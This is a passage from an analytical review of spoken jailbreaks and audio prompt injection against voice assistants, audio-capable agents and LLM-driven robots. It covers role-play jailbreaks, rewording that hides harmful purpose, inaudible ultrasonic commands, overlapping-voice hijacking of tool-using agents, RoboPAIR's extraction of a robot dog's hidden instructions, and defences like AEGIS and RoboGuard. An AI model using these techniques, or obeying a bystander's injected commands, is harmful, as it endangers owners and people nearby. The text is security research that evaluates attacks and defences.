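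The role-play result raises the most concern about bystanders. The researchers wrote each version once and played it once, without adjusting it to the model's replies. The recordings averaged about 25 seconds, which is short enough that a person could memorise one. The device would still need to listen to the end, which GPT-4o's voice mode did not always do in 2024.

Feng and colleagues also made 20 versions of each plain request in different voices and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate was 45.8%, the highest figure in their study. When they instead altered the sound of the recording in 20 ways, the rate was 22.3%.

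Their overall average of 24.5% combines all of these results, including the plain requests. It is useful for comparing defences, but it does not describe any particular attacker's chances.

### What repeated tries do to the figures

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each jailbreak attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 30 independent attempts will succeed about 45% of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45). A researcher who reports the 45% figure has measured it correctly, but someone with only one chance to speak would succeed 2% of the time.

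A model may refuse some requests every time and often answer others, so repeated tries help less than they would if each try were independent. Qwen2-Audio gave a harmful answer on 28.1% of Yang and colleagues' tries. At that rate, five independent tries would succeed at least once for 81% of questions, but the actual figure was 56.7%. Researchers therefore have to report both the single-try and many-try success rates, because the first can't be calculated from the second.

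Feng and colleagues' test with 20 voices can be compared with a single try, because the first of the 20 matched the plain requests in voice and style. Someone with one try would have succeeded 7.1% of the time, less than a sixth as often as with all 20. No one person could have produced the full set, which included ten languages, male and female voices, and speakers of three age groups.

The number of tries also changes how safe a commercial model looks. In Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o complied with 3.3% of plain spoken requests. Trying 18 altered recordings of each request raised this only to 5.7%, but trying up to 600 raised it to 65.4%. The two tests used different alterations, so the extra tries may not explain the whole difference. Attacks with an average success rate above 60% typically took at least 100 seconds per request, which Peng and colleagues considered impractical outside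 a laboratory.

Hughes and colleagues found that success kept growing with the number of tries N, roughly according to

−log(attack success rate) = aN⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. From the first 1,000 tries they could predict the audio results at 7,200 to within 2.5 percentage points on average. Extra tries therefore continued to help, though each one helped less than the one before.

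An attacker might do all this searching at home and bring only the recording that worked, which would make them an equipped attacker. The recording would still be unreliable. Across their experiments, Hughes and colleagues found that an input that had worked once produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when they sent it again.

The next table shows how many tries each result is based on. "Per request" means the researchers counted a request as a success if any try worked.

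| Study | What the researchers changed | Tries per request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Nothing | 1 | 23.3% |
| Shen and colleagues | Wording, as a story in two turns | 1 | 77.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Nothing | 5 | 69.1% |
| Hughes and colleagues | Sound of the recording | Up to 7,200 | 59–87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Nothing | 1 | 21.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Sound of the recording | 18 | 54.2% |
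| Peng and colleagues | Sound of the recording | Up to 600 | 88.9% |
| Peng and colleagues | Wording, to be more persuasive | 40 | 90.4% |
| Peng and colleagues | Wording, revised after each reply | Up to 30 | 96.2% |
| Song and colleagues | Wording, using known jailbreaks | 1 | 13.7–94.5% |
| Feng and colleagues | Nothing | 1 | 7.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | Wording, as role-play | 1 | 37.6% |
| Feng and colleagues | Voice and language | 20 | 45.8% |
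| Feng and colleagues | Sound of the recording | 20 | 22.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Wording and tone, revised after each reply | Up to 30 | 73.0–98.3% |

A visitor walking past a robot may get out only one sentence before someone notices, but a guest alone with a smart speaker for an afternoon can try almost as many times as its owner. The figures for repeated attempts are more relevant to the guest, though most of those attacks also require software to alter the recordings or rewrite the requests.

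### Defences that judge what someone says

Developers can screen requests with a separate guard model before they reach the voice model, or give the voice model a defensive prompt, which is a written instruction to refuse anything harmful. On average in Feng and colleagues' tests, the prompt stopped more attacks than the guard model did, but models given the prompt refused nearly half of harmless requests.

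The guard was good at catching blunt requests, lowering the success rate of those that pressed the model to ignore its rules from 17.6% to 0.4%. It lowered the success rate for role-play from 37.6% to 16.2%, but for the 20 voices only from 45.8% to 44.1%. It took about 0.14 seconds to check each recording. The defensive prompt lowered the success rates for both role-play and the 20 voices to just under 10%.

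The prompt's drawbacks varied by model. MiDashengLM's refusal rate for harmless requests rose only from 5% to 14%, while its average attack success rate fell from 32.0% to 10.7%. MOSS-Audio-8B's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 12% to 59%. With Voxtral Small, the prompt raised the success rate of one attack, burying a request among harmless tasks, from 39% to 50%. A developer would therefore have to test the prompt on their own model.

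The harmless requests in this test could involve sensitive subjects such as drugs or fraud, so a household robot would probably refuse ordinary chores at a lower rate than these figures. The test did not measure that rate.

A filter can also check the model's reply instead of the request. Peng and colleagues found that Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta, lowered the average attack success rate over all their tests from 53.7% to 35.7%. The models' accuracy on a spoken quiz barely changed, from 40.3% to 40.2%. The most effective of three defensive prompts lowered the attack success rate slightly further, to 34.1%, but accuracy fell to 34.0%. Filtering the reply looks like the better choice for a voice assistant. For a robot, the filter would also have to check the function calls.

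These defences work without examining the model's internal states. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined those states in six open models to find out why spoken jailbreaks succeed, and published the results in September in *AEGIS*. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's internal state, and the classifiers for the middle and later layers could still distinguish successful jailbreaks from harmless requests. Yet the probability that the model would begin a refusal stayed near zero. The information that the request was dangerous was still present in the models, but it did not trigger a refusal.

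This result may still be compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that representations of harmful and harmless speech overlapped inside Qwen-Audio. They plotted the representations in two dimensions, which may hide a distinction that a classifier can find. The two groups also tested mostly different models.

AEGIS, the defence that Liao and colleagues built on this finding, reads the internal state at a middle layer and computes a risk score g between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, it changes the state h of each later layer:

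h ← h + α · g · B(A(h)).

A and B are small matrices trained to make the model more likely to refuse, and α sets the strength of this correction. A higher risk score produces a larger correction, and requests below the threshold get none. When the researchers removed the risk score and applied the correction to every request, Qwen2-Audio refused 21.9 percentage points more harmless requests than it did with no correction, compared with 5.3 points more for the selective version.

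Across the six models and three benchmarks, AEGIS reduced the share of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4%. When Liao and colleagues excluded the benchmark being tested from the training data, the share was 2.6%, which is a better guide to how AEGIS would handle unfamiliar attacks. AEGIS also increased refusals of harmless requests by an average of about seven percentage points, from about 17%.

That is a much better trade-off than either defence in Feng and colleagues' study offered, although the two teams used different tests. The result also shows that weak refusal of spoken requests is partly a training problem that can be fixed. But installing AEGIS requires access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model cannot add it. Liao and colleagues also did not test AEGIS against attackers who know about it and design their requests to get around it.

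They also tried transcribing the speech before giving it to Qwen2-Audio, which is roughly what a transcribing pipeline does. On harmful dialogues between several speakers, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 42.5% to 3.2%. On a second benchmark the rate hardly changed, and on the third it rose from 16.7% to 31.1%. Developers therefore can't assume that a transcribing pipeline will refuse more reliably than a speech-native model.

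### What would settle the point

The most useful test would use current commercial products with all their normal protections on. The newest commercial models in these comparisons are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. Feng and colleagues warn that their results for open models may not carry over to commercial voice services, whose additional safety layers could behave differently.

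Researchers would give each product the same requests typed and spoken by real people, with some stated plainly and others set in a story short enough to remember. They would report first tries separately from later ones and judge whether each answer was harmful, rather than whether it contained an apology. Typing in a transcript of each recording would help distinguish weaker refusal from mishearing. Including harmless requests would show whether a product was safe only because it refused too much.

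The test would have to be large, because commercial models comply with few plain requests. Suppose a model complies with 1% of typed requests and 2% of spoken ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

requests of each kind, where 7.84 is the constant that corresponds to those two percentages. Peng and colleagues used 246. Using the same requests in both forms would reduce the number somewhat.

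A bystander without equipment would be unlikely to jailbreak current products if they refused nearly all of the spoken stories on the first try. But if the products complied as often as the open models did with role-play, a bystander could get past the refusal by reciting a memorized story, as long as the device heard the stranger and accepted the request.

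## Whether an attack carries across a room

Most researchers who measured refusals gave the model their requests as audio files, but a bystander's audio first has to cross a room and pass through a microphone. Some attacks that succeed every time as files fail every time in a room, although attackers who prepare their audio for the room can often make the attacks work again. Those attackers all used loudspeakers, and researchers have hardly tested what a person could do from the same spot just by talking.

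### What happens to sound on the way

Sound gets weaker with distance. In the open, moving from distance d₁ to distance d₂ lowers its level by

20 × log₁₀(d₂ ÷ d₁) decibels,

or about 6 decibels for each doubling. When Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, their laptop was 10 cm from the phone. At 2 m, the sound travelling straight to the phone would have been 26 decibels weaker, perhaps no louder than a television in the background.

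Indoors, walls and furniture also reflect sound, so the microphone picks up delayed copies along with the original. Chen and colleagues treat this echo as the main source of distortion. The device may then alter the sound, for example by reducing noise or compressing the recording. If the user is already talking, their voice and the attack reach the model mixed together.

People can follow speech through much of the distortion a room adds, and developers train speech systems to do the same. Computed audio is more fragile because the attacker has adjusted small details of the sound until a particular model responds to them, and an echo can wipe those details out.

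Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, measured how much less often an attack on the open model Qwen2-Audio works when it is played aloud. They used full access to the model's internals to compute a few seconds of noise that made it produce a phrase of their choice. The noise worked in every test when given to the model as a file, but never when played from a laptop and recorded on an iPhone. When they allowed for the effects of the room in computing the noise, the success rate rose to 70%, and to 100% with more preparation.

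Even then, changing the recording's sample rate by 20% reduced the attack's success rate to zero, as did compressing it at any of the five settings tested. Full-strength noise reduction also stopped the attack, but milder noise reduction and a written instruction to ignore background noise had no effect. A phone's ordinary sound processing might therefore block such an attack by accident, though Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about the processing could prepare for it. They also fed the iPhone recording to the model themselves, so the test did not require a real assistant to wake up or act on it.

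Attackers faced similar problems with older voice assistants. In 2017 DolphinAttack sent commands to assistants as ultrasound, and in 2018 CommanderSong hid them in music. Liu and colleagues point out that such attacks typically assumed a quiet room and a device that nobody was using.

### AudioJailbreak, from file to loudspeaker

Chen and colleagues tested their attack, AudioJailbreak, as audio files and by playing it aloud in a room. Their strong adversary, who controls the whole request, wanted answers to harmful requests. Their weak adversary, who adds sound after the user has finished speaking, wanted the assistant to answer an ordinary question with one fixed, rude refusal. This would make the assistant useless to its owner but would not produce dangerous information.

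The attack audio was computed on eight open speech-native models: Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio, Mini-Omni, Mini-Omni2, SALMONN, LLaMA-Omni, BLSP and LLaSM. When the audio was supplied as files, with a separate recording for each request, the weak adversary succeeded almost every time. The strong adversary succeeded at least once in ten tries for 46% or more of the requests, depending on the model.

They also tried the recordings on three models whose internals they had not used, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio. The strong adversary never succeeded against GPT-4o-Audio. The weak adversary succeeded at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of requests, depending on which open model had produced the recording. These recordings were also supplied as files, so the results don't show that anyone could attack GPT-4o-Audio from across a room.

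In the room tests, a smart speaker played the attack to an iPhone in a room 10 m long, with an air conditioner running and people talking outside. Against Qwen-Audio, the strong adversary succeeded on 88% of requests from 2 m, again counting any success in ten tries. For the weak adversary, a second loudspeaker stood in for the user, and both loudspeakers were 1 m from the phone. The success rate was 100% when they were on opposite sides of the phone and 70% when they were on the same side. The weak adversary's recordings failed completely when they were not prepared for echo, even though the researchers set no limit on how strongly the sound could be altered.

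They then repeated the weak adversary's test from further away with all eight models. The table gives the range across the models, with the average in brackets.

| Distance | Successful tries | Requests with a success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 66–84% (78%) | 94–100% (99%) |
| 2 m | 40–68% (60%) | 40–92% (81%) |
| 3 m | 22–44% (37%) | 30–70% (60%) |

An attacker with one chance would be about half as likely to succeed at 3 m as at 1 m. At 3 m, about 40% of the requests failed on all ten tries.

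Timing is another difficulty for the weak adversary. The researchers' equipment detected the end of the user's request and started the attack automatically. They tested delays of up to a tenth of a second, and few people could start speaking that quickly. A person might not need to, since many assistants keep listening for longer, but the researchers didn't test later interruptions.

In a side comparison, Chen and colleagues played the spoken fictional stories, free of computed noise, that Shen and colleagues had used on GPT-4o. The stories succeeded about as often over the air as they did as files. This is the most useful result for judging what a bystander could do, since it suggests that a room is much less of an obstacle to plain speech than to computed sound. Even as files, however, the stories succeeded less often than computed audio on nearly every model, so this result does not make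 them a reliable attack.

Other attackers have used sound that people cannot hear. *Sirens' Whisper* reports that, in tests, commercial models failed to refuse up to 94% of hidden requests played through ordinary loudspeakers. It also notes that air strongly absorbs such high-pitched sound and that small changes in position or angle affect what the microphone receives. Chen, Wang and colleagues hijacked 13 models by making barely noticeable changes to audio, with average success rates of 79% to 96%, but their attacker has to tamper with audio that the user gives the model.

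### A second voice over the user's

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a third party's instruction overlaps with the user's instead of coming after it. They put 11 models that accept audio in charge of more than 50 simulated tools. The tasks came from eight areas of daily life, including banking, navigation and smart-home control. In one run, the user asked the agent to turn up the air conditioning, and it switched off the burglar alarm.

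The researchers generated both voices with a speech synthesiser and mixed them by computer. They made 2,160 attack recordings in ten ways. Some were inaudible, some were audible but hard to make out, and others were ordinary speech that the user might not understand, such as a foreign language. They processed the recordings to help them work when mixed with the user's voice. Another language model then judged whether the agent had obeyed the intruder.

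On average, the agents did so 49.4% of the time. The average for each kind of recording ranged from about 6% to 82%, so the overall figure depends heavily on which kinds the researchers included. The table gives each agent's results and how often it completed the user's harmless task.

| Agent | Harmless tasks completed, no attack | Harmless tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
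| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 41.0% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 36.8% | 59.7% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 79.5% | 26.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.0% | 26.3% | 55.6% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 87.5% | 20.2% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 23.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 83.0% | 29.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 34.6% | 45.1% |
| MiMo-Audio | 66.5% | 12.7% | 44.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 61.5% | 16.9% | 32.9% |
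| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 10.1% | 27.0% |

Even when the attacks failed, they often kept the agents from completing the users' tasks. The agents completed 76% of these tasks on average without interference, but only 25% under attack. In at least a quarter of the runs, the agent did neither what the user wanted nor what the intruder wanted.

Attack success stayed level or rose slightly as the intruder's words covered more of the user's speech. Completion of the user's own task dropped sharply, often to below 20% when the overlap exceeded three quarters. Talking over an intruder therefore gave the user little protection, at least when the two voices were mixed on a computer.

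### Why the lowest figure is not robustness

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the intruder least often, in 27.0% of runs. But it completed only 42% of harmless tasks when nobody interfered, so it might have failed to carry out many of the intruder's instructions even if its own user had given them.

Dividing each agent's attack success rate by its completion rate without an attack roughly corrects for this. The result is 0.64 for Flash-Lite, almost the same as the 0.65 calculated from the 11 agents' averages, so relative to what it could do, Flash-Lite was about as easy to hijack as the others. Gemini 3 Pro's ratio is 0.74, which shrinks the gap between the two models from a factor of 2.6 to about 1.2. These ratios are only a guide, because the intruder's tasks may have been easier or harder than the user's.

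Liu and colleagues call the pattern a "capability paradox" and suggest that better hearing makes advanced models more sensitive to hidden instructions. Across the 11 agents, the correlation between completing harmless tasks and falling for attacks is 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Without Flash-Lite it drops to 0.63, still fairly strong for such different models. But capable agents are also better at choosing the right tool once they have understood an instruction, which could explain the pattern too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by playing each agent the intruder's instruction alone to see whether the agent can carry it out.

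Qwen3-Omni-Flash is the main exception. It completed more harmless tasks than any other agent, yet attacks succeeded against it less often than average, and its ratio of 0.48 is the lowest of the 11. So a capable model isn't necessarily an unusually easy target. Gemini 3 Pro completed more of its users' tasks under attack than any other agent, so the owner of a weaker agent would have gained little from that agent's lower attack success rate.

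### Distance, angle and a phone on sale

Liu and colleagues also played their attacks in real rooms. Success generally fell with distance, more so for inaudible attacks than for audible ones. In the most detailed results beyond 2 m, they played a foreign-language instruction to three unnamed models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 m, and it succeeded in 10 of the 12 cases. One failure was at 3 m, with a model that the same attack worked on at 4 and 5 m, so chance probably played a part. These cases show that an attack can work from 5 m away, but not how often.

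With the loudspeaker half a metre from the device, the average success rate also depended on direction, falling from 69% straight ahead to 28% from the side. Some combinations still worked about half the time from the side. The researchers repeated each combination 20 times, which makes the angle test stronger evidence than the distance test, although half a metre is close enough to touch the device.

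The researchers then attacked a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone whose assistant can operate apps. They played inaudible attacks using a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, and the phone carried out the intruder's instruction about 60% of the time. The paper doesn't give a distance for these trials. In a separate demonstration, the phone sent out its user's location. The text describes the office where this happened as noisy, but the illustration labels it quiet, so it is unclear how much noise the attack had to overcome.

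The phone test is the best evidence that an outsider can take over an assistant through the air, because it targeted a product on sale with its own protections. However, the outsider needed laboratory equipment. The researchers said that more phones, smart speakers and smart glasses still needed testing. They also warned that the model judging the sandbox results could misread an agent's response. They reported their findings to the makers of Doubao and Qwen but do not claim that either company confirmed or fixed the problem.

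### What people in the room notice

An attack may fail if the user hears it, because the user can cancel the action or confront the speaker. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a listening study with 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 40. Each took part in 30 trials, ten for each broad type of attack, which gave 600 judgements. Neither the volunteers nor the people running the trials knew when an attack would come. The user's request was always about the weather and a travel route, and sessions took place indoors and outdoors.

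The volunteers often noticed the distorted attacks because of the odd noises, but few noticed the inaudible ones. When an attack used dialect or foreign speech, they tended to hear the voice without understanding the request. The study supports the claim that an attacker with the right equipment can go unnoticed by adults in this age range, but it included no children, who usually hear high-pitched sound better.

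Chen and colleagues got a similar result in an online listening test with 30 people. Listeners judged 83% of the undisguised recordings harmful, but heard no instruction in most of those disguised as music or sound effects.

A bystander has no such disguise, so an owner who is in the room will usually hear any command spoken loudly enough to reach a device across it. Speaking a language the owner doesn't know might help and needs no equipment, but Liu and colleagues used synthetic speech for their foreign-language attacks. A bystander who is alone with the device wouldn't need to hide the command.

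### What an unaided voice has done

None of these attack studies had a person walk into a room and speak to someone else's device. The closest evidence comes from *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested how voice assistants respond to ordinary interruptions, where a second person cuts in with a correction, a suggestion or an irrelevant remark. If one person asks whether to order the new pasta and a companion says to get the usual, an assistant may treat both sentences as coming from one person who changed their mind.

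They gave about 2,000 such interruptions to five models, including ChatGPT-4o-audio, and scored each reply on whether the model took up a useful interruption or ignored any other kind. The models did this between 19% and 24% of the time. In a second test, a single voice spoke both parts of a conversation. ChatGPT-4o-audio's replies to the one-voice and two-voice versions were almost identical, scoring 0.93 on a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The change of voice seems to have made little difference to how the model interpreted the request.

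Most of these voices were synthetic, but the researchers also collected 100 real samples from meetings, a television comedy, and their own recordings in places such as echoing rooms and outdoors. They tested one untrained model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on the real samples, and it followed the rule 17% of the time, compared with 24% for the synthetic voices. Real voices therefore confused the model at least as much as synthetic ones, though 100 samples are too few to show that they confused it more.

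The results do not measure how often a stranger's command would succeed, because a model could also break the rule by ignoring a useful correction, which would be a nuisance but would not put the stranger in control. Lee and colleagues also kept only recordings that a speech recogniser could transcribe without error. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded every case in which the second voice was too faint or muffled to transcribe correctly. Their study is evidence that a model may accept a second person's words once it has heard them, but it does not show how often a microphone across the room would pick those words up.

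The table shows what each study used in place of a stranger. In the test by Shen and colleagues, the phone's own user made the requests.

| Study | Source of the words or noise | How it reached the model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Synthetic speech | Laptop loudspeaker to a live phone app | 10 cm |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Computed noise | Laptop loudspeaker to a phone recording | Not given |
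| Chen and colleagues | Computed audio and synthetic speech | Smart speaker to a phone recording | 1–3 m |
| Liu and colleagues, room tests | Processed synthetic speech | Loudspeaker to a device's microphone | Up to 5 m |
| Liu and colleagues, phone test | Processed synthetic speech | Loudspeakers to a live commercial phone | Not given |
| Lee and colleagues | Synthetic speech and some recorded people | Audio files | None |

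An equipped attacker can therefore get instructions to some models from several metres away. The attack on a commercial phone also worked, but from an unstated distance. The evidence for an unaided voice is only indirect. Plain synthetic speech lost little of its effect over the air, and models often treated a second voice as part of the user's request. Both findings suggest that a person could carry out an attack without equipment, perhaps more easily than the problems with computed audio imply, but neither measures how often this would work.

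### The test that would settle it

To test whether a bystander's command works from a distance, researchers would need a voice assistant or robot that people can buy, with its factory settings, in a furnished room. Volunteers with different voices and accents would each ask it to do something harmless that only the owner should be able to order. They would speak at a normal volume from 1, 2, 3 and 5 m, both while the owner was silent and while the owner was talking to the device. Since no model should refuse such a harmless request, a failure would probably be due to the room, the microphone or a check on who is speaking.

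The researchers would then play recordings of the same volunteers through a loudspeaker from the same positions. If the recordings succeeded no more often than the live voices, equipment would add little for an attacker using plain speech. Where the device kept a transcript, the researchers would also check it for the spoken words, to distinguish speech that was too faint from speech that the device picked up but did not act on. A second round could use the kind of short story that got past refusals in earlier tests.

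The number of attempts matters most if the device seems safe. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty failures in a row would leave room for a success rate of 14%, which is far too high for a lock or a robot arm. Bringing the limit down to 1% would take about 300 attempts at each distance, preferably by many different people, so that the attempts are close to independent.

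## What RoboPAIR showed on three robots

After a stranger's words reach a robot, the planner must still comply and the robot must move. The best-known evidence on these two steps is from Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. In October 2024, they reported that their main method jailbroke three robotic systems in every trial, though only one of the systems accepted spoken requests.

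RoboPAIR is an automated search that uses three language models. One repeatedly rewrites a harmful request, another scores the target's replies, and a third checks whether the robot could run what the target wrote.

The researchers chose seven harmful tasks for each system and tried each task five times with each method, for 35 trials per method. Two human experts checked the results. As a baseline, the researchers asked directly for the harmful action. They also tried fixed, human-written rewordings and PAIR, an older method that searches for prompts that jailbreak chatbots.

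### A driving model without a car

Nvidia's Dolphins is an open language model for driving. It takes a short video clip and some text, and answers in text. Robey and colleagues had full access to the model. They typed requests about seven clips from a public driving dataset, such as telling the model to hit a bus, drive off a bridge or ignore a red light. They counted an attempt as successful when the model wrote a plan that would be dangerous if a vehicle followed it.

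These trials show that typed text can get a driving model to write a dangerous plan, but no vehicle moved, so they don't show that a car would carry it out. Choi wrote in the article on RoboPAIR that researchers could manipulate self-driving systems into colliding with pedestrians, which a reader could easily mistake for a report of an actual collision. The plans may also have had little to do with the video clips, since Dolphins refused nearly every request that referred directly to the video while describing the harm, and generally complied when the clip was only background.

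### A wheeled robot that takes typed text

The Jackal, made by Clearpath Robotics, is a small wheeled vehicle that academics often use for research. In this experiment, GPT-4o was its planner, and the user typed requests to it. The researchers knew the planner's instructions and the system's design but could not adjust the sensors or bypass the list of functions the planner was allowed to call.

The seven tasks included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone, secretly watching people and driving into someone. A trial counted here only if the robot carried out the actions, but some tasks, such as finding the most harmful place to set off a bomb, involved more talking than moving. In the bomb example Robey and colleagues published, the Jackal inspected a person sitting at a desk and then named the spot beside them.

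Once jailbroken, the robot sometimes offered suggestions of its own, such as using desks and chairs as weapons. A chatbot could have written the same thing, so these suggestions are better evidence about the language model than about the risk of putting it in a robot.

### A robot dog and a phone app

The Unitree Go2 is a robot dog that costs as little as $3,500. Its voice mode transcribes speech and passes the text to one of OpenAI's models, which writes function calls for the dog to run. Robey and colleagues could reach the model only by speaking.

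RoboPAIR works best when given the robot's list of functions, which Unitree had not published. The researchers therefore extracted the hidden instructions from the dog's model, which included the list. They then ran the search offline, using those instructions with OpenAI's models, and read the finished requests aloud into Unitree's iPhone app. A trial counted only if the dog physically performed the action.

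The researchers believed that the robot dog used GPT-3.5, mainly because its replies repeatedly named that model when they asked. Since such replies can be wrong, they also ran the search with GPT-4. The table gives the number of successes out of 35 for each system.

| Way of asking | Dolphins (typed) | Jackal (typed) | Go2 (spoken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Fixed rewording that leaves out the harmful purpose | 35 | 32 | 34 |
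| Fixed wrapper around the harmful request | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 with GPT-3.5, 13 with GPT-4 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 with either model |

The five plain requests that worked on Dolphins were all for driving through a stop sign. PAIR did poorly partly because its requests tended to produce a story or an explanation instead of an action. The fixed rewordings did nearly as well as RoboPAIR and required no search.

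### What a stranger beside the dog would still need

The Go2 trials show that a spoken jailbreak can make a commercially available robot move. The app had to transcribe a long request well enough for the model to act on it, and then the dog had to perform the action. Some jailbreaks contain strings of meaningless characters that are hard to read aloud, so Robey and colleagues made sure that RoboPAIR wrote ordinary sentences. Their published example for the dog is about 95 words long and takes nearly 40 seconds to say at a normal pace. A person could memorise it, but an owner in the room would have plenty of time to notice.

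The model received only text, so the trials do not show that speech weakened its refusals. The Go2 carried out two more plain requests than the Jackal, but the robots used different models, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

In every spoken trial, the person speaking also had the phone. The researchers had borrowed the dog from a colleague's laboratory, so they had no owner to get past. This arrangement made one of the four steps of an attack easy, getting the system to hear the request, and all but guaranteed another, getting it to accept the request. The trials did not test whether the dog would respond to a person standing next to it while its owner had the phone, or whether the app would pick up that person's voice from across a room.

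Robey and colleagues write that their attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 require physical access, which makes them much harder for an outsider to carry out. A bystander is already close to the robot but would not normally have the owner's phone. *RIPA* similarly notes that RoboPAIR's requests did not go through a robot's sensors. That is true of all three systems, although the words reached the Go2 as sound.

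Robey published a translation of the dog's hidden instructions in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, a blog post about the experiment. The instructions present the speaker as the dog's owner, include a warning that speech recognition may confuse words that sound alike, and give absolute priority to executing commands correctly. Nothing in them tells the model to consider who is speaking, so if a stranger's words reached the model, it would probably treat them as the owner's. The app could still block the stranger earlier, for example by requiring a phone that the owner has paired with the dog.

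For a bystander, the phone looks like a bigger obstacle than the jailbreak. The fixed rewordings worked in 31 and 34 of the 35 spoken trials, and a person can say one without using a computer or knowing the dog's hidden instructions.

### How much 35 out of 35 proves

A perfect score in 35 trials does not mean that the true success rate is 100%. If the trials are independent, the lowest rate p that fits the result at the two-sided 95% level satisfies p³⁵ = 0.025, so

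p = 0.025^(1/35) ≈ 0.90.

But the 35 trials were five repeats of seven tasks, and repeats of the same task tend to turn out alike. On the Jackal, the fixed wrapper's five failures were all on the covert surveillance task, and so were PAIR's five successes. If the trials had been independent, the chance that all five failures would have been on the same task is about 1 in 46,000.

In the extreme case, where the five repeats of a task always agree, the experiment amounts to seven observations. The lower bound is then

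0.025^(1/7) ≈ 0.59.

The appropriate bound is probably between 59% and 90%. It applies only to tasks like the seven the researchers picked, which were not a random sample of everything a person might ask a robot to do.

The 100% figure also allows for repeated attempts, since RoboPAIR could rewrite each request up to ten times. On the Go2 it did so offline, so the robot dog heard only the finished version, but somebody still had to prepare it. The university's announcement, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* (Wojcik, 2024), says that RoboPAIR needed "just days" to reach 100%.

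The rate for plain spoken requests is closer to what an unprepared passer-by could achieve, but it is much less certain. Three successes in 35 trials are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 23%, and allowing for the repeats would widen that range.

### Why a harmless-sounding movement can injure

Robey and colleagues found that the requests needed surprisingly little disguise. They asked whether an algorithm like RoboPAIR was necessary, and concluded that robots controlled by language models are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs".

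Their explanation is that a robot's actions are harmful only in certain circumstances. Instructions for building a bomb are dangerous no matter who is in the room when a chatbot writes them. Walking forward one metre is dangerous only if someone is in the way. Let h(a, s) be 1 if action a causes harm in situation s, and 0 if it does not. For the same action, there can be two situations with

h(a, s₁) = 0 and h(a, s₂) = 1.

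A check based only on the action can't distinguish walking forward when the way is clear from walking forward when someone is in the way. It must either forbid walking forward, which makes the robot useless, or allow it and sometimes let the robot walk into someone.

The problem was clearest when the researchers left out the harmful purpose and asked only for the movements that made up the task. The three systems complied in 101 of 105 trials. For one of the robot dog's tasks, delivering a bomb, the movements were a short walk followed by sitting down, which would be harmless if the dog were carrying nothing.

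These trials partly measured how often a robot does ordinary things when asked, which is a reason not to read the 101 as 101 injuries narrowly avoided. But the planner had already refused the harmful version of each request, and the refusal was still in its conversation history. It carried out the movements after being told what they were for, so the failure was not only a lack of information about its surroundings.

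"Fundamentally unaligned" still seems too strong. The three systems refused 96 of the 105 plain harmful requests, so their training had given them some ability to recognise a bad purpose. They failed to connect that purpose with the movements that would achieve it. Other researchers go further than Robey and colleagues and argue that an attacker needs no jailbreak.

Some of the danger came from the 24 functions Unitree had given the Go2's planner, one of which turns off obstacle avoidance. Robey and colleagues got the planner to call that function, and the robot dog would then collide with anything in its path. If Unitree removed the function, people near the dog would be safer from this attack even if the planner's judgement did not improve.

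### RoboGuard checks the plan

Robey and colleagues doubted that filters built for chatbots would protect robots, because those filters check the wording of a request but not the robot's surroundings. They called for filters that take the surroundings into account and put hard physical limits on the robot. In 2025, members of the same group released RoboGuard, which checks the planner's output before the robot acts on it.

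RoboGuard starts from general safety rules in plain language, such as "do not block emergency exits". A language model reads the rules together with the robot's current map and turns them into exact conditions for that place. It writes them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen, or never happen, over time. If the map shows a fire door in region 5, for example, the rule about exits might become

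□¬parked(region 5),

where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". An ordinary program then goes through the plan step by step and detects any step that would break a condition.

Huang and colleagues explain in their survey that RoboGuard keeps its safety rules separate from anything an attacker can write, and that it can repair an unsafe plan as well as reject it. This separation makes it harder to jailbreak. If an attacker tells the planner that it is acting in a film, and the planner produces a plan to park the robot in front of a fire door, the checker receives the plan without the film story.

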